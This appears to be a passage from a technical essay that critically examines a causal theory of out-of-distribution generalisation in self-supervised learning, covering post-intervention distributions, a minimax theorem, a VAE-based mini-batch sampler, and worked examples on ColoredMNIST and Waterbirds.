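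Effective robustness can fall while accuracy on shifted data rises. Suppose ordinary accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, which raises the expected accuracy on shifted data from 50% to 62%. If actual accuracy on shifted data rises from 56% to 62%, effective robustness drops from 6 points to zero. The model still improves on shifted data, but more slowly than expected. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning gives lower accuracy on shifted data than a probe on the frozen encoder.

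Longer fine-tuning can also make unusual inputs harder to detect. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tested text classifiers at checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The classifiers had converged after 3,000 steps. With further training, nearly all combinations of model and detection method got worse at recognising texts from outside the training distribution, even though validation loss didn't rise. The study didn't measure whether the classifiers labelled these texts correctly, so it isn't evidence that accuracy falls on shifted data.

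In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues compared finished models and found that, on some datasets, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on shifted data. They argue that earlier comparisons could miss this because they included too narrow a range of models, often trained and selected for ordinary accuracy. This inverse relation between models does not show that accuracy on shifted data declines within a training run, since every model compared may have improved on shifted data until its training ended.

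In 2024, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that label noise together with irrelevant features can produce an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A model may fit wrong labels by relying on irrelevant features, which can do little harm on ordinary test data but cause many errors when those features shift.

In ColoredMNIST, training and test accuracy have an especially simple inverse relation, though it comes from choosing between two features and not from memorising noise. If a classifier chooses at random for each image whether to predict from shape or colour, using colour more often lowers test accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for every point it adds to training accuracy.

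## A mini-batch as a classification task: the causal argument

Robinson and colleagues showed that a feature shared by every image in a mini-batch can't help a contrastive encoder pick out the positive. The make-up of the mini-batch can therefore change what the encoder learns, even if the loss and the augmentations stay the same.

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, build a causal theory around the batch. They argue that an encoder trained on batches in which the shortcut is independent of the anchor has the lowest possible worst-case risk. Their main theorem comes from work on supervised classification, where its premises are plausible, but several of those premises are much harder to satisfy in SSL.

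### Anchors as labels

Supervised training moves each image's prediction towards its label. SSL similarly moves the positive's embedding towards the anchor's, so Qiang and colleagues treat the anchor as an implicit label. A batch of $N$ images then becomes a classification task with $N$ classes and one positive example in each. The next batch contains other images, so it is a different task with different classes.

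SimCLR already treats a mini-batch as a classification task, because its loss is that of a classifier choosing between candidates. The comparison is looser for SimSiam and MAE, which make no such choice. For MAE, Qiang and colleagues take the complete image as the anchor and the masked image as the positive. To cover all these methods, they describe training as maximising $p_f(x^{\text{label}}\mid x^+)$, the probability that the model assigns to the anchor $x^{\text{label}}$ given the positive $x^+$.

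They use this view to explain why SSL encoders transfer well. An encoder trains on a huge number of small tasks, and a user's task is another one. This resembles meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks to do well on new ones. Their example tasks are telling cats from dogs, cars from aeroplanes, and birds from fish.

The explanation is plausible for ordinary transfer, but it doesn't cover the failures that matter most here. In an appendix, Qiang and colleagues redefine out-of-distribution generalisation as success on new tasks from the same distribution of tasks. Moving from classifying cats and dogs to classifying birds and fish fits that definition, but a test set where the background now predicts the wrong bird may not, because the training tasks need not include anything like it.

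### A hidden variable behind the positive

To explain why the encoder also learns shortcuts, Qiang and colleagues write down how a positive comes about:

$$x^+ = F(s, x^{\text{label}}) + \epsilon.$$

Here $s$ is a hidden variable such as background, colour or style, $F$ is an invertible function, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise. This is a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable arises from its causes. The anchor and $s$ both cause the positive. The model doesn't specify how the anchor and $s$ are related, because their relationship may differ from batch to batch.

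Qiang and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets. In ColoredMNIST, the colour depends on the digit's class. In PACS, which contains images in styles such as sketch, cartoon and photograph, the style may change between batches. The function $F$ is the same throughout, and only the relation between the anchor and $s$ changes. They conclude that no single causal correction can remove the influence of $s$ from every task.

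Their Proposition 3.1 claims that the trained model will use $s$ to match the two halves of a pair. The proof simplifies the problem to two classes. Let $y = \pm 1$ indicate whether a view belongs with the anchor, with both values equally likely, and let $\bar y = \pm 1$ be a second label that agrees with $y$ with probability $p$. The model sees two sets of features:

$$F_x \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_x,\ \sigma_x^2 I), \qquad F_s \sim \mathcal N(\bar y\,\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I).$$

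The features $F_x$ depend directly on $y$. The features $F_s$ depend on $\bar y$, so they carry information about $y$ only through the agreement between the two labels. With $a = \mu_x^\top F_x/\sigma_x^2$ and $b = \mu_s^\top F_s/\sigma_s^2$, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that the view belongs with the anchor:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid F_x,F_s)}{P(y=-1\mid F_x,F_s)} = 2a + \ln\frac{p\,e^{b}+(1-p)\,e^{-b}}{(1-p)\,e^{b}+p\,e^{-b}}.$$

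The best classifier uses $F_s$ unless $p = 0.5$, where the last term is zero. With perfect agreement, the term becomes $2b$, and $F_s$ enters the log-odds as directly as $F_x$. At $p = 0.9$, the term can shift the log-odds by at most $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in either direction, however clearly the shortcut appears.

The mathematics is sound, but its link to SSL is weaker. The same derivation appears in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022), where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the labels of two supervised tasks and the meaning of $p$ is clear. Qiang and colleagues instead describe $\bar y$ as the label for not being the anchor. Taken literally, this makes $\bar y$ the opposite of $y$, so $p$ is always 0 and $F_s$ is another set of features for the same label. The argument works only if $\bar y$ labels something separate from $y$, such as whether the view has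 a water background.

Their proof also works out only the two extreme cases. It distinguishes them by whether views from different pairs are easy or hard to tell apart, although the formula depends on $p$, not on this difficulty.

Because one encoder learns from all the batches, a correlation that varies between batches is harmful in this model only if it doesn't average out. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in half the batches and 10% in the other half. The average agreement is 50%, so if a view doesn't reveal which kind of batch it came from, the best single classifier gives the shortcut no weight.

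*Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (2023), by some of the same researchers, adds that the best classifier uses the irrelevant features even at $p = 0.5$ if there are few training samples. Small samples do contain chance correlations, and in 256 random examples, agreement typically differs from one half by about 3 percentage points. But these deviations go in both directions, so they should also largely cancel over thousands of batches.

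In Qiang and colleagues' proposition, the optimal classifier for the task uses $s$. An encoder that relies on $s$ has therefore learned the training task well, and its performance suffers when the relation between $s$ and the label changes. This is at odds with their statement that reliance on $s$ may keep SSL from learning each task effectively.

### The post-intervention distribution

If the harm comes from the link between the anchor and $s$, one remedy is to train on data without that link. Qiang and colleagues consider the set $\mathcal D$ of all distributions of the form

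$$p(x^+, x^{\text{label}}, s) = p(x^+\mid x^{\text{label}}, s)\;p(x^{\text{label}})\;p(s\mid x^{\text{label}}),$$

where the last two factors are always positive. Every distribution in the set shares the first factor, which is the unchanging process that generates images. A post-intervention distribution (PID) is one in which $s$ no longer depends on the anchor:

$$p^{\text{PI}}(x^+, x^{\text{label}}, s) = p(x^+\mid x^{\text{label}}, s)\;p(x^{\text{label}})\;p(s).$$

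A post-intervention distribution (PID) is named for an imagined experiment in which someone sets the background at random, regardless of the anchor. Under a PID, the images still have backgrounds, but these are useless for predicting the anchor. Qiang and colleagues try to approximate a PID by choosing which images go into each batch.

Qiang and colleagues adapt the definition and the theorem about it from *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022), which is about supervised classifiers trained on data from several domains. They replace the class with the anchor and the domain with the mini-batch.

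| | Wang and colleagues | Qiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Image | Positive |
| Label | Class, such as a digit | Anchor, itself an image |
| Hidden variable | Colour or style, for example | Background, colour or style |
| Environment | Domain | Mini-batch |
| Examples per label | Many | One pair |
| Distribution without the shortcut link | Balanced distribution | PID |

Wang and colleagues also require all classes to be equally common in the balanced distribution. The definition of a PID omits this condition, but the proof uses it. A batch satisfies the condition because each anchor appears once.

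### The minimax theorem

Theorem 3.4 of Qiang and colleagues states that the model that is optimal on a PID is minimax optimal, meaning that no model has a lower worst-case risk over $\mathcal D$. The proof is easier to follow with $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label or anchor, and $m$ for the number of labels.

The argument also assumes that once the input $x$ is known, $s$ gives no further information about $y$ under the PID. This can fail even if $y$ and $s$ are independent to begin with. A dark patch in a photograph could come from a dark bird or from dusk, and learning that it was dusk makes a dark bird less likely. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the image carries separate traces of $y$ and $s$, with independent noise.

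Under these assumptions, the loss of the balanced classifier in any environment $e$ is

$$\mathcal L^e = \ln m - \mathbb E_{p^e(y,s)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x\mid y,s)\,\big\|\,p^{\text{PI}}(x\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the loss from guessing at random. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the images for one label differ from the mixture of all labels with the same $s$. It is never negative, so the balanced classifier never does worse than guessing in any environment. This guarantee is useful because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can do much worse than guessing.

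To show that the balanced classifier is also the best choice, the proof compares it with the optimal classifiers for other environments. Wang and colleagues assume that the environments are diverse enough that, if $y$ and $s$ are dependent in one of them, the classifier that is optimal there does worse than guessing in some other environment. Each of these classifiers therefore has a worst-case loss above $\ln m$, the loss from guessing, while the balanced classifier's is at most $\ln m$. The proof also shows that every balanced environment leads to the same classifier, so it doesn't matter how common each background is.

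Wang and colleagues state the diversity condition in their theorem. Qiang and colleagues leave it out of theirs, but use it in the proof and mention in the text that $\mathcal D$ must be sufficiently large and diverse. They also claim optimality over all models $f$, but their proof covers only models that are optimal for some environment.

### An example with colour

An example in the style of ColoredMNIST illustrates the theorem's guarantee. The two labels are equally common, and shape and colour are independent given the label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees with it 90% of the time in training but 10% at test.

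The classifier fitted to the training data multiplies the odds from the two features, which are 3 to 1 for shape and 9 to 1 for colour. If both indicate the correct label, the odds for that label are 27 to 1, a probability of 96.4%. If they conflict, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the label that colour indicates. The balanced classifier uses only shape.

| Shape | Colour | Share of training data | Share of test data | Fitted: probability of correct label | Balanced: probability of correct label |
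|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 67.5% | 7.5% | 96.4% | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 7.5% | 67.5% | 25% | 75% |
| Wrong | Right | 22.5% | 2.5% | 75% | 25% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.5% | 22.5% | 3.6% | 25% |

Averaging the negative logarithm of these probabilities gives the losses below, in nats.

| Classifier | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
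| Fitted to the training data | 0.28 | 1.70 | 90% | 10% |
| Balanced | 0.56 | 0.56 | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

The fitted classifier's test loss is more than twice that of guessing because it is confidently wrong. Real networks behave similarly. When Wang and colleagues trained ordinary supervised networks on ColoredMNIST with random mini-batches, the networks had 10.0% accuracy on the reversed colours.

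In this example, robustness also reduces performance when the correlation holds. If colour still agrees with the label 90% of the time, the balanced classifier is 15 points less accurate than the fitted one and has twice the loss. Its loss is lower than the fitted classifier's only if colour agreement falls below about 74%.

This contradicts a claim in the appendices of Qiang and colleagues. They argue that minimising the worst-case loss minimises the loss in every environment, because the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss in any environment. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Lowering the maximum lowers the upper bound on every loss, but it doesn't necessarily minimise each one. Here, the balanced classifier has the lowest worst-case loss, but its training loss is 0.56 when 0.28 is possible.

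### How diverse the environments must be

Some condition on the environments is necessary, because ignoring colour is a mistake if colour predicts the label well in every environment. For example, if colour agreement always stays between 80% and 90%, a classifier fitted to the 80% environment has a loss of at most 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the balanced one.

However, the condition that Wang and colleagues chose is stronger than necessary, and the colour example violates it. A classifier fitted to a training environment with 55% colour agreement relies on colour only slightly. Even if colour contradicts the label on every test image, the classifier's loss is 0.64, which is still better than guessing. The same is true for any agreement between 50% and about 58%. Since $\mathcal D$ includes environments with such weak correlations, the condition fails on the set that the theorem is about.

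The conclusion still holds in this example, for a simpler reason. In the environment where colour carries no information, shape is the only guide to the label, so no classifier can have a loss below 0.56 there, and every classifier's worst-case loss is at least 0.56. The balanced classifier has exactly this loss in every environment, so no classifier has a lower worst-case loss. This argument requires the set of environments to include a balanced one and shape to be equally informative whatever the colour, but it doesn't require every rival classifier to do worse than guessing.

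The main idea is therefore sound for supervised problems like this one, though the published condition is too strict. A digit can be red or green, many examples share each label, and colour is not part of what makes a digit a 4. All three of these facts change when an anchor image replaces the digit.

### An anchor already contains its background

The equation for the positive treats the anchor and the background as separate inputs, but the anchor is a view of a photograph and often shows the same background as the positive. When both views show a lake, it is because the photograph does, not because a variable outside the anchor added one.

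Qiang and colleagues cite von Kügelgen and colleagues to support their equation. In the cited model, however, a background that survives augmentation counts as content, which the two views share. Qiang and colleagues treat such a background as a separate input, $s$, even though it may well be identical in the two views.

The set $\mathcal D$ also requires every anchor to have a positive probability of occurring with every value of $s$. This is reasonable for digits, since the data can contain both red and green 4s, but not when each "class" is a single photograph. For a particular photograph of a duck on a lake, the probability of a forest background is essentially zero, because cropping and colour changes will never put that duck in a forest. The environments in which it appears there therefore don't correspond to anything SSL could sample.

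If the anchor fully determines $s$, the two can be independent only if $s$ is the same for every anchor in the batch. In an appendix, Qiang and colleagues describe a successful batch as one where the background information is the same throughout, so training can focus on the foreground. That is a sensible goal, but a batch with only one background violates the PID definition's requirement that every pairing be possible, even though it satisfies the independence requirement.

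Another problem is that $s$ may contain too much detail. Wang and colleagues require that the label can't be recovered from the hidden variable, because otherwise the image could be generated without using the label. Colour meets this requirement, since many digits are red, but a detailed description of the scenery may not, because it can identify a single photograph. Qiang and colleagues represent $s$ as a high-dimensional vector that can take infinitely many values, so it could easily hold that much detail.

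A coarse $s$, such as "land or water", avoids this problem but doesn't capture the finer details of the background. In a batch where all the backgrounds are water, an encoder could still match the views by their waves. A PID for the coarse variable therefore removes the land-or-water shortcut but doesn't force the encoder to use the bird's features.

The difficulty is more basic for MAE. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction has to encode the background. They compare the PID to backdoor adjustment, a standard method in causal inference that averages over a confounding variable to remove its influence. They think this explains the benefit for methods that match views but would be the wrong explanation for MAE, and they offer the minimax theorem to explain both. But MAE's anchor is the complete picture. If $s$ is the picture's background, it is part of the anchor, so $s$ and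 the anchor can be independent only if all the backgrounds are alike.

### An anchor is not the label a user wants

Qiang and colleagues limit their theory to cases where $s$ has no meaning for the task. They can assume this when the task is matching views, but the background may be the core feature in a user's later task. The theorem does not provide a way to decide in advance which variables belong in $s$.

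Even when the user wants to classify birds, the theorem bounds the loss for identifying anchors, not the loss of a linear probe that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The Waterbirds training set shows how much these two losses can differ. A batch drawn at random from the images with land backgrounds would be about 98% landbirds, so by the same arithmetic as for the contrastive loss, representing the class would lower the loss by only about 0.08 nats. In a batch from the water backgrounds, where 15% are landbirds, it would lower the loss by 0.42 nats.

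Both savings are small next to the 5.55-nat loss from guessing at random among 256 candidates. The encoder can remove most of that loss only by telling individual photographs apart. Making the background constant removes one feature that competes with the core feature, which may well help, but it doesn't make the class worth learning. To make it worth learning, a batch would also need more images of the rare class on each background, and choosing those images requires class labels or a good substitute.

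Qiang and colleagues respond to doubts about whether anchors are accurate labels by attributing any inaccuracy to Bayesian error, the error that remains even for the best possible classifier. This would be a fair answer if anchors were noisy versions of the class labels, like the flipped labels in ColoredMNIST. But two photographs of ducks have different anchors, and the contrastive loss penalizes similar embeddings for them even though a bird classifier should treat them alike. Predicting the anchor is a different task from predicting the class, so a model that does the first perfectly can still produce poor embeddings for classifying birds.

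The labels also change with every batch. The theorem compares environments that share the same $m$ labels and differ in how $s$ depends on them. In SSL, that means showing the same photographs again with other backgrounds. A downstream test has new photographs and new classes, so the theorem doesn't cover it even if every other premise holds. Qiang and colleagues address this gap by treating SSL as learning a distribution of tasks. They argue that a low average loss on the training tasks leads to a low expected loss on the test tasks. That step requires the training and test tasks to come from the same distribution, and they don't when a shortcut that held in training no longer holds at test time.

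Given these objections, training on a PID doesn't guarantee the best worst-group accuracy for an SSL encoder with a linear probe. Choosing batches by their background may still be a good idea, because even without the theorem, an encoder is less likely to represent the water if the water never helps it reduce its training loss. Without the guarantee, the case for the method depends on how well its sampling works and on the accuracy it achieves.

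### Optimal models and training time

The theorem compares models that have reached the lowest loss on their training distributions. It doesn't include training steps, learning rates or starting weights, so it can't predict whether an encoder learns the shortcut before the core feature, or when worst-group accuracy will rise or fall. Two encoders trained on the same PID could approach the same optimum in very different ways, and if one is stopped early, it may still depend heavily on whatever it learned first.

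Qiang and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images after 400 and 1,000 epochs of pretraining, but they don't report how accuracy on shifted data changes during pretraining. Their results therefore don't show whether ordinary batches make an encoder less robust as training continues, or whether better batches would prevent this.

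## Building batches in which the shortcut carries no information

If photographs had background labels, we could approximate a PID by using those labels to choose images. Unlabelled data have none, so Qiang and colleagues train a second model to estimate the shortcut variable $s$, then fill each mini-batch with images whose estimates are similar. Their sampler replaces the random draw of the batch and leaves the SSL method's loss, augmentations and settings unchanged.

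The sampler should produce batches whose examples are nearly the same in whatever the second model stores in $s$. This can help a contrastive encoder only if $s$ is the shortcut, and it helps for a different reason than the published proof gives.

### Estimating the hidden variable

The second model is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its inference network turns the input into a normal distribution over $s$, and its decoder reconstructs an image from a value drawn from that distribution. Here the decoder has to reconstruct the positive $x$, and both networks also receive the anchor $y$.

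A VAE needs a prior, a distribution for $s$ before the model has seen $x$. Qiang and colleagues take it from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution:

$$p^e(s\mid y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i(s_i)}{K_i^e(y)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{ij}(s_i)\,\lambda^e_{ij}(y)\Big].$$

Here $e$ is the mini-batch and $n$ is the number of dimensions of $s$. The functions $Q_i$ and $T_{ij}$ are the same for all batches, $\lambda^e_{ij}(y)$ determines how the anchor shifts the distribution, and $K_i^e$ normalizes the distribution. The sampler uses $T_{ij}(s_i) = a_{ij}s_i$, with coefficients $a_{ij}$ that the model learns.

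The paper gives $Q_i(s_i)$ as $e^{-s_i/2}$, which can't be right for an $s_i$ that can take any real value, because its product with another exponential of a linear function has an infinite integral. With $e^{-s_i^2/2}$ and $k=1$, the prior is normal with variance 1 and mean $a_i\lambda_i^e(y)$. Qiang and colleagues adapt a supervised method from Wang and colleagues, who use a normal prior of this kind for digit images, so the exponent is probably just missing a square.

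Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{q(s\mid x,y)}\big[\ln p_f(x\mid s,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,p^e(s\mid y)\big]-\alpha\sum_{i,j}A_{\cdot i}\cdot A_{\cdot j},$$

where $q$ is the output of the inference network and $p_f$ is the decoder's distribution for the positive. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the estimate of $s$ close to what the anchor predicts. The third is meant to make the columns of the coefficient matrix $A=[a_{ij}]$ orthogonal, so that they don't duplicate each other.

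### From estimates to a batch

The matching step comes from studies of medical treatments. If doctors give a new drug mostly to older patients, comparing treated and untreated patients directly would confuse the effect of the drug with that of age. Researchers can instead compare patients with the same propensity score, which is the probability of getting the drug. Among those patients, age no longer predicts who was treated.

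More generally, a balancing score is any function $b(s)$ such that $s$ and $y$ are independent once $b(s)$ is fixed. With $m$ possible labels, the propensity score is a vector of $m$ probabilities, one for each label. In SSL the labels are the anchors, and Qiang and colleagues treat them all as equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y_j\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid y_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(s\mid y_i)}.$$

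The sampler then works as follows:

1. For each pair in the dataset, draw one value of $s$ from the inference network's output.
2. Compute its propensity vector over all the anchors in the dataset.
3. Choose a pair at random to start the batch.
4. Add the $a$ pairs whose vectors are closest to that of the starting pair.

The batch then has $a+1$ pairs. Qiang and colleagues measure closeness with a quantity such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for distributions with no overlap.

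Suppose a dataset has six photographs, and a number $s$ measures how watery each scene is. The prior for each anchor is normal with variance 1 and mean +1 for the three photographs with water or −1 for the three on land. The duck on the lake has $s = 1.4$, which makes each water anchor $e^{2.8} = 16.4$ times as probable as each land anchor. The six probabilities must sum to 1, so they are 0.314 for each water anchor and 0.019 for each land anchor.

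| Photograph | Drawn $s$ | Probability of each water anchor | Probability of each land anchor | Distance from duck on lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on lake | 1.4 | 0.314 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Gull over sea | 0.9 | 0.286 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| Sparrow by pond | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.134 | 0.092 |
| Duck in meadow | −0.3 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.214 |
| Robin in wood | −1.1 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| Sparrow in field | −1.6 | 0.013 | 0.320 | 0.501 |

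With $a = 2$, a batch that starts from the duck on the lake also includes the gull and the sparrow by the pond. All three show water, so water can't help an encoder tell them apart. A batch that starts from the sparrow by the pond includes the duck in the meadow (distance 0.030) and the gull (0.044), so it contains both backgrounds. The sparrow's drawn value was close to the boundary, and a different draw could have given a different batch.

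The sampler also uses some images more often than others. If each photograph starts one batch, the sparrow by the pond and the duck in the meadow each appear in four of the six batches, but the duck on the lake and the sparrow in the field each appear in only two. Images near the middle of the range have neighbours on both sides, so they get more weight in training.

The example assumes that the prior differs between anchors, as its formula requires, but the paper's description of the implementation doesn't explain where this difference comes from. A network computes $\lambda^e$ from the average of all images in the batch during training, and from the average of the whole dataset during sampling. If the network receives nothing else, every anchor has the same prior. Each propensity vector then consists of $m$ equal numbers, all the distances are zero, and the "closest" pairs are chosen arbitrarily.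 The method can work as intended only if $\lambda^e$ also depends on the individual anchor.

### What the model can identify

A VAE can fit the same images with different hidden variables, which raises the question of whether the estimated $s$ means anything. Qiang and colleagues answer with an identifiability theorem. It says that, under certain conditions, any two sets of parameters that give the same distribution of images are related by

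$$T\big(f^{-1}(x)\big)=W\,T'\big(f'^{-1}(x)\big)+c,$$

where $W$ is an invertible matrix, $c$ is a constant vector, and $f^{-1}$ recovers $s$ from the image. If the true hidden variables are hue and brightness, for instance, the model may return their sum and their difference. This ambiguity does no harm to the matching, because an invertible change of variables multiplies every $p(s\mid y_j)$ by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

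The theorem requires the functions $T_{i1},\dots,T_{ik}$ to be linearly independent. All of these functions are multiples of $s_i$, so any two of them are linearly dependent whatever the coefficients are. Orthogonal columns in $A$ therefore can't ensure independence, although Qiang and colleagues argue that they do. The condition can hold only for $k=1$, when $A$ has a single column and orthogonality between columns doesn't apply.

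The theorem also requires $nk+1$ combinations of label and environment whose $\lambda$ values differ in enough directions. In the supervised version, this limits how many dimensions $s$ can have. ColoredMNIST's two classes and two training environments give four combinations, so Wang and colleagues use a three-dimensional hidden variable. Qiang and colleagues point out that SSL has easily enough combinations because every image counts as a class. But their environments are random batches from the same dataset, so they are much alike. The average of 256 random images varies only a sixteenth as much as a single image does, so nearly all the differences in $\lambda$ would have to come from the anchors.

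Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't show that $s$ is the background. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the model identifies the spurious variable. They rely on the assumption that the exponential-family prior describes the true relation between the anchor and the spurious variable, which they call a strong assumption and leave for future research. They also cite their experimental results as evidence that the method works.

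Robinson and colleagues showed that a contrastive encoder suppresses features that are constant across the anchor, the positive and the negatives. Matching on $s$ therefore makes the encoder rely less on the scenery if $s$ encodes the scenery. But if $s$ encodes the shape of the bird, the batches fill up with similar birds, and training suppresses the core feature instead.

The decoder's design gives some reason for concern. In the supervised version, the decoder receives the class, such as "4", which doesn't specify the digit's colour, so the colour has to come from the hidden variable $s$. Wang and colleagues checked this by changing the class while keeping $s$ fixed. The reconstructed images kept their colour and some aspects of style, but the shape changed to another digit.

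In the SSL version, the decoder receives the anchor image, which may already show the lake. To reconstruct the positive, it then needs $s$ only for what differs between the two views, such as crop position or colour change. Matching on those differences would produce batches with similar crops instead of similar backgrounds. For MAE, the anchor is the complete picture, so $s$ only has to indicate which patches are missing. The model could still store the background in $s$, but reconstruction doesn't require it.

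### Balancing classes and balancing single images

The supervised method by Wang and colleagues comes with a guarantee that depends on the number of matches. For each randomly drawn example, their algorithm picks $a$ of the other $m-1$ labels at random. For each of these labels, it then adds the example with the closest balancing score. If every match is exact, the labels among examples with hidden variable $Z$ have the distribution

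$$\hat p(Y\mid Z)=\frac{p+(1-p)\,a/(m-1)}{a+1},$$

where $p$ is the share of label $Y$ among those examples in the original data. To see why, take red digits and the label 4. The starting example is a 4 with probability $p$. If it isn't, 4 is among the $a$ added labels with probability $a/(m-1)$. The expected number of 4s in the group is therefore $p+(1-p)\,a/(m-1)$, and dividing by the group's size of $a+1$ gives the formula.

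Suppose 90% of red digits are 4s and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine digits. The table shows how matching changes these shares.

| Matched examples, $a$ | Red digits that are 4s | Red digits with each other label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 45.6% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 18.9% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% |

With $m = 10$ classes, balancing the labels completely requires $a = m-1 = 9$ matches per example, but $a = 4$ already removes eight ninths of the imbalance. Wang and colleagues chose $a = 4$ for their ColoredMNIST by validation. They explain that exact matches are unlikely in practice, so each extra match improves the balance but also brings in more poorly matched examples.

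This scheme doesn't carry over to SSL, because each anchor has only one pair. A dataset of digits contains many red 7s, so the algorithm can choose the label 7 and then search the examples with that label for a good match. In SSL, the "label" is a particular image, such as one photograph of a duck, so choosing the label also fixes the example, leaving nothing to search. Complete balance would require $a = m-1$, which for ImageNet means putting the entire dataset of more than 1.2 million images in one batch.

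Qiang and colleagues' algorithm therefore takes the pairs with the closest scores, whichever anchors they have. But their proof that the resulting batch follows a PID (Theorem 4.7) still begins with uniform random draws of labels, as in the supervised version. It then leaves out the formula above and assumes that matching doesn't change the distribution of labels at a given score. From this it derives

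$$\hat p(y\mid s)=p(y\mid s),$$

and notes that the balanced distribution is identical to the original one. This is the opposite of what the theorem needs. If the new distribution equals the old one, the anchor depends on $s$ as much as before, so the batch follows a PID only if the original data already did. The theorem also sets no condition on $a$, although in the supervised version the balance depends on it.

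The paper's appendix gives a better, informal argument. By the definition of a balancing score, $s$ and the anchor are independent among pairs with the same score. So if all the pairs in a batch have the same score, $s$ can't help predict the anchor within that batch. This is compatible with the equation from the proof if the equation describes all the batches pooled together. The pooled batches still contain lakes with ducks and woods with robins in roughly the original proportions, but each batch has only one type of scene.

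In SSL, however, this independence is usually trivial. In the six-photograph example, the propensity vector changes whenever $s$ changes, so two pairs have the same vector only if they have the same $s$. With normal priors, the same is true for an $n$-dimensional $s$ unless the anchors' means all lie in a space of fewer than $n$ dimensions. A perfectly matched batch therefore has a constant $s$, and a constant is independent of everything. Perfect matches also have probability zero because $s$ is continuous, and the theorem doesn't cover approximate matches.

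### Independent of the class or constant in the batch

Matching can make the shortcut independent of the label, so that water no longer predicts waterbirds, or nearly constant within each batch, so that water no longer helps distinguish the images. Independence from the label is enough for a supervised classifier, which only has to predict the label. But a contrastive encoder has to tell individual images apart, and the background helps with that just as much whether or not it correlates with the label.

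The table applies the earlier bit count to Waterbirds. It shows how many nats the encoder can remove from its loss by representing the background, and how many more by then adding the class of bird. In a group-balanced batch, each combination of class and background makes up a quarter of the images.

| Type of batch | Gain from background | Further gain from class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.17 |
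| Group-balanced | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One background | 0 | 0.17 on average |
| One background, classes balanced | 0 | 0.69 |

Group balancing makes the class much more useful, because the background no longer predicts it. But it also makes the background slightly more useful than in random batches, because land and water backgrounds become equally common. An encoder can therefore still lower its training loss by learning the background first.

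Qiang and colleagues' sampler is meant to achieve the third row of the table, because it controls only $s$. Achieving the last row would also require class labels. The table accounts only for the difference between land and water, not for finer details of the scenery.

A test by Wang and colleagues shows that independence is what matters in the supervised case. They used the known colour of each digit instead of an estimated $s$ and matched every example with nine others of the same colour. A varying fraction of these groups had ten different labels, and the rest had only one label each. Every group had a single colour, so only the mix of labels differed. Accuracy on shifted data rose with the fraction of groups that had ten different labels. The test doesn't establish the same result for a contrastive loss, because such a loss doesn't use class labels.

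For MAE, neither effect clearly discourages the encoder from using the background. MAE's loss is a sum of reconstruction errors, one for each image, and the other images in the batch don't affect them. Regrouping the same images changes their order but not the total loss over an epoch. The sampler could still affect MAE by showing some images more often, as in the six-photograph example, or by making successive updates less alike. The argument that the shortcut becomes useless for telling images apart applies only to methods that compare images within a batch.

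### Computing cost on ImageNet

Qiang and colleagues give the computational complexity of sampling as $O(D^2nk)$ per mini-batch, where $D$ is the number of images in the dataset. It is quadratic in $D$ because each image has a propensity vector with $D$ entries. For 1.2 million images, the vectors would hold 1.44 trillion probabilities and take up about 5.8 terabytes at four bytes each. The RTX 4090 graphics cards used in the experiments have 24 gigabytes of memory.

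An epoch with batches of 256 has about 4,700 batches, so repeating the whole calculation for each one would be extremely slow. Wang and colleagues, whose method also scales quadratically, suggest finding the matches before training or using a more efficient search. In SSL, matching in advance would mean fixing one augmented view and one draw of $s$ for each image, or repeating the matching periodically.

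Long propensity vectors are also poorly suited to measuring the distance between images. Suppose that $s$ has 64 dimensions, the most that Wang and colleagues used, and that in each dimension the prior means of different photographs vary as much as the values of $s$ for a single photograph. For a typical image among 1.2 million, the propensity vector then puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the image's own anchor. Two such vectors barely overlap, so the distance between almost any two images is close to the maximum of $\ln 2$, and the choice of neighbours depends on tiny differences in distance. The equivalent problem in medical studies is that some patients were certain to get the drug, so no untreated patients are comparable to them.

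Matching on $s$ itself would avoid both problems. By Qiang and colleagues' criterion, any function of $s$ from which one can compute the propensity vector is a balancing score, so $s$ is one. Storing 64 numbers per image for all of ImageNet would take about 0.3 gigabytes, and standard nearest-neighbour software can search a table of that size quickly.

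## What changing the sampling did to accuracy on shifted data

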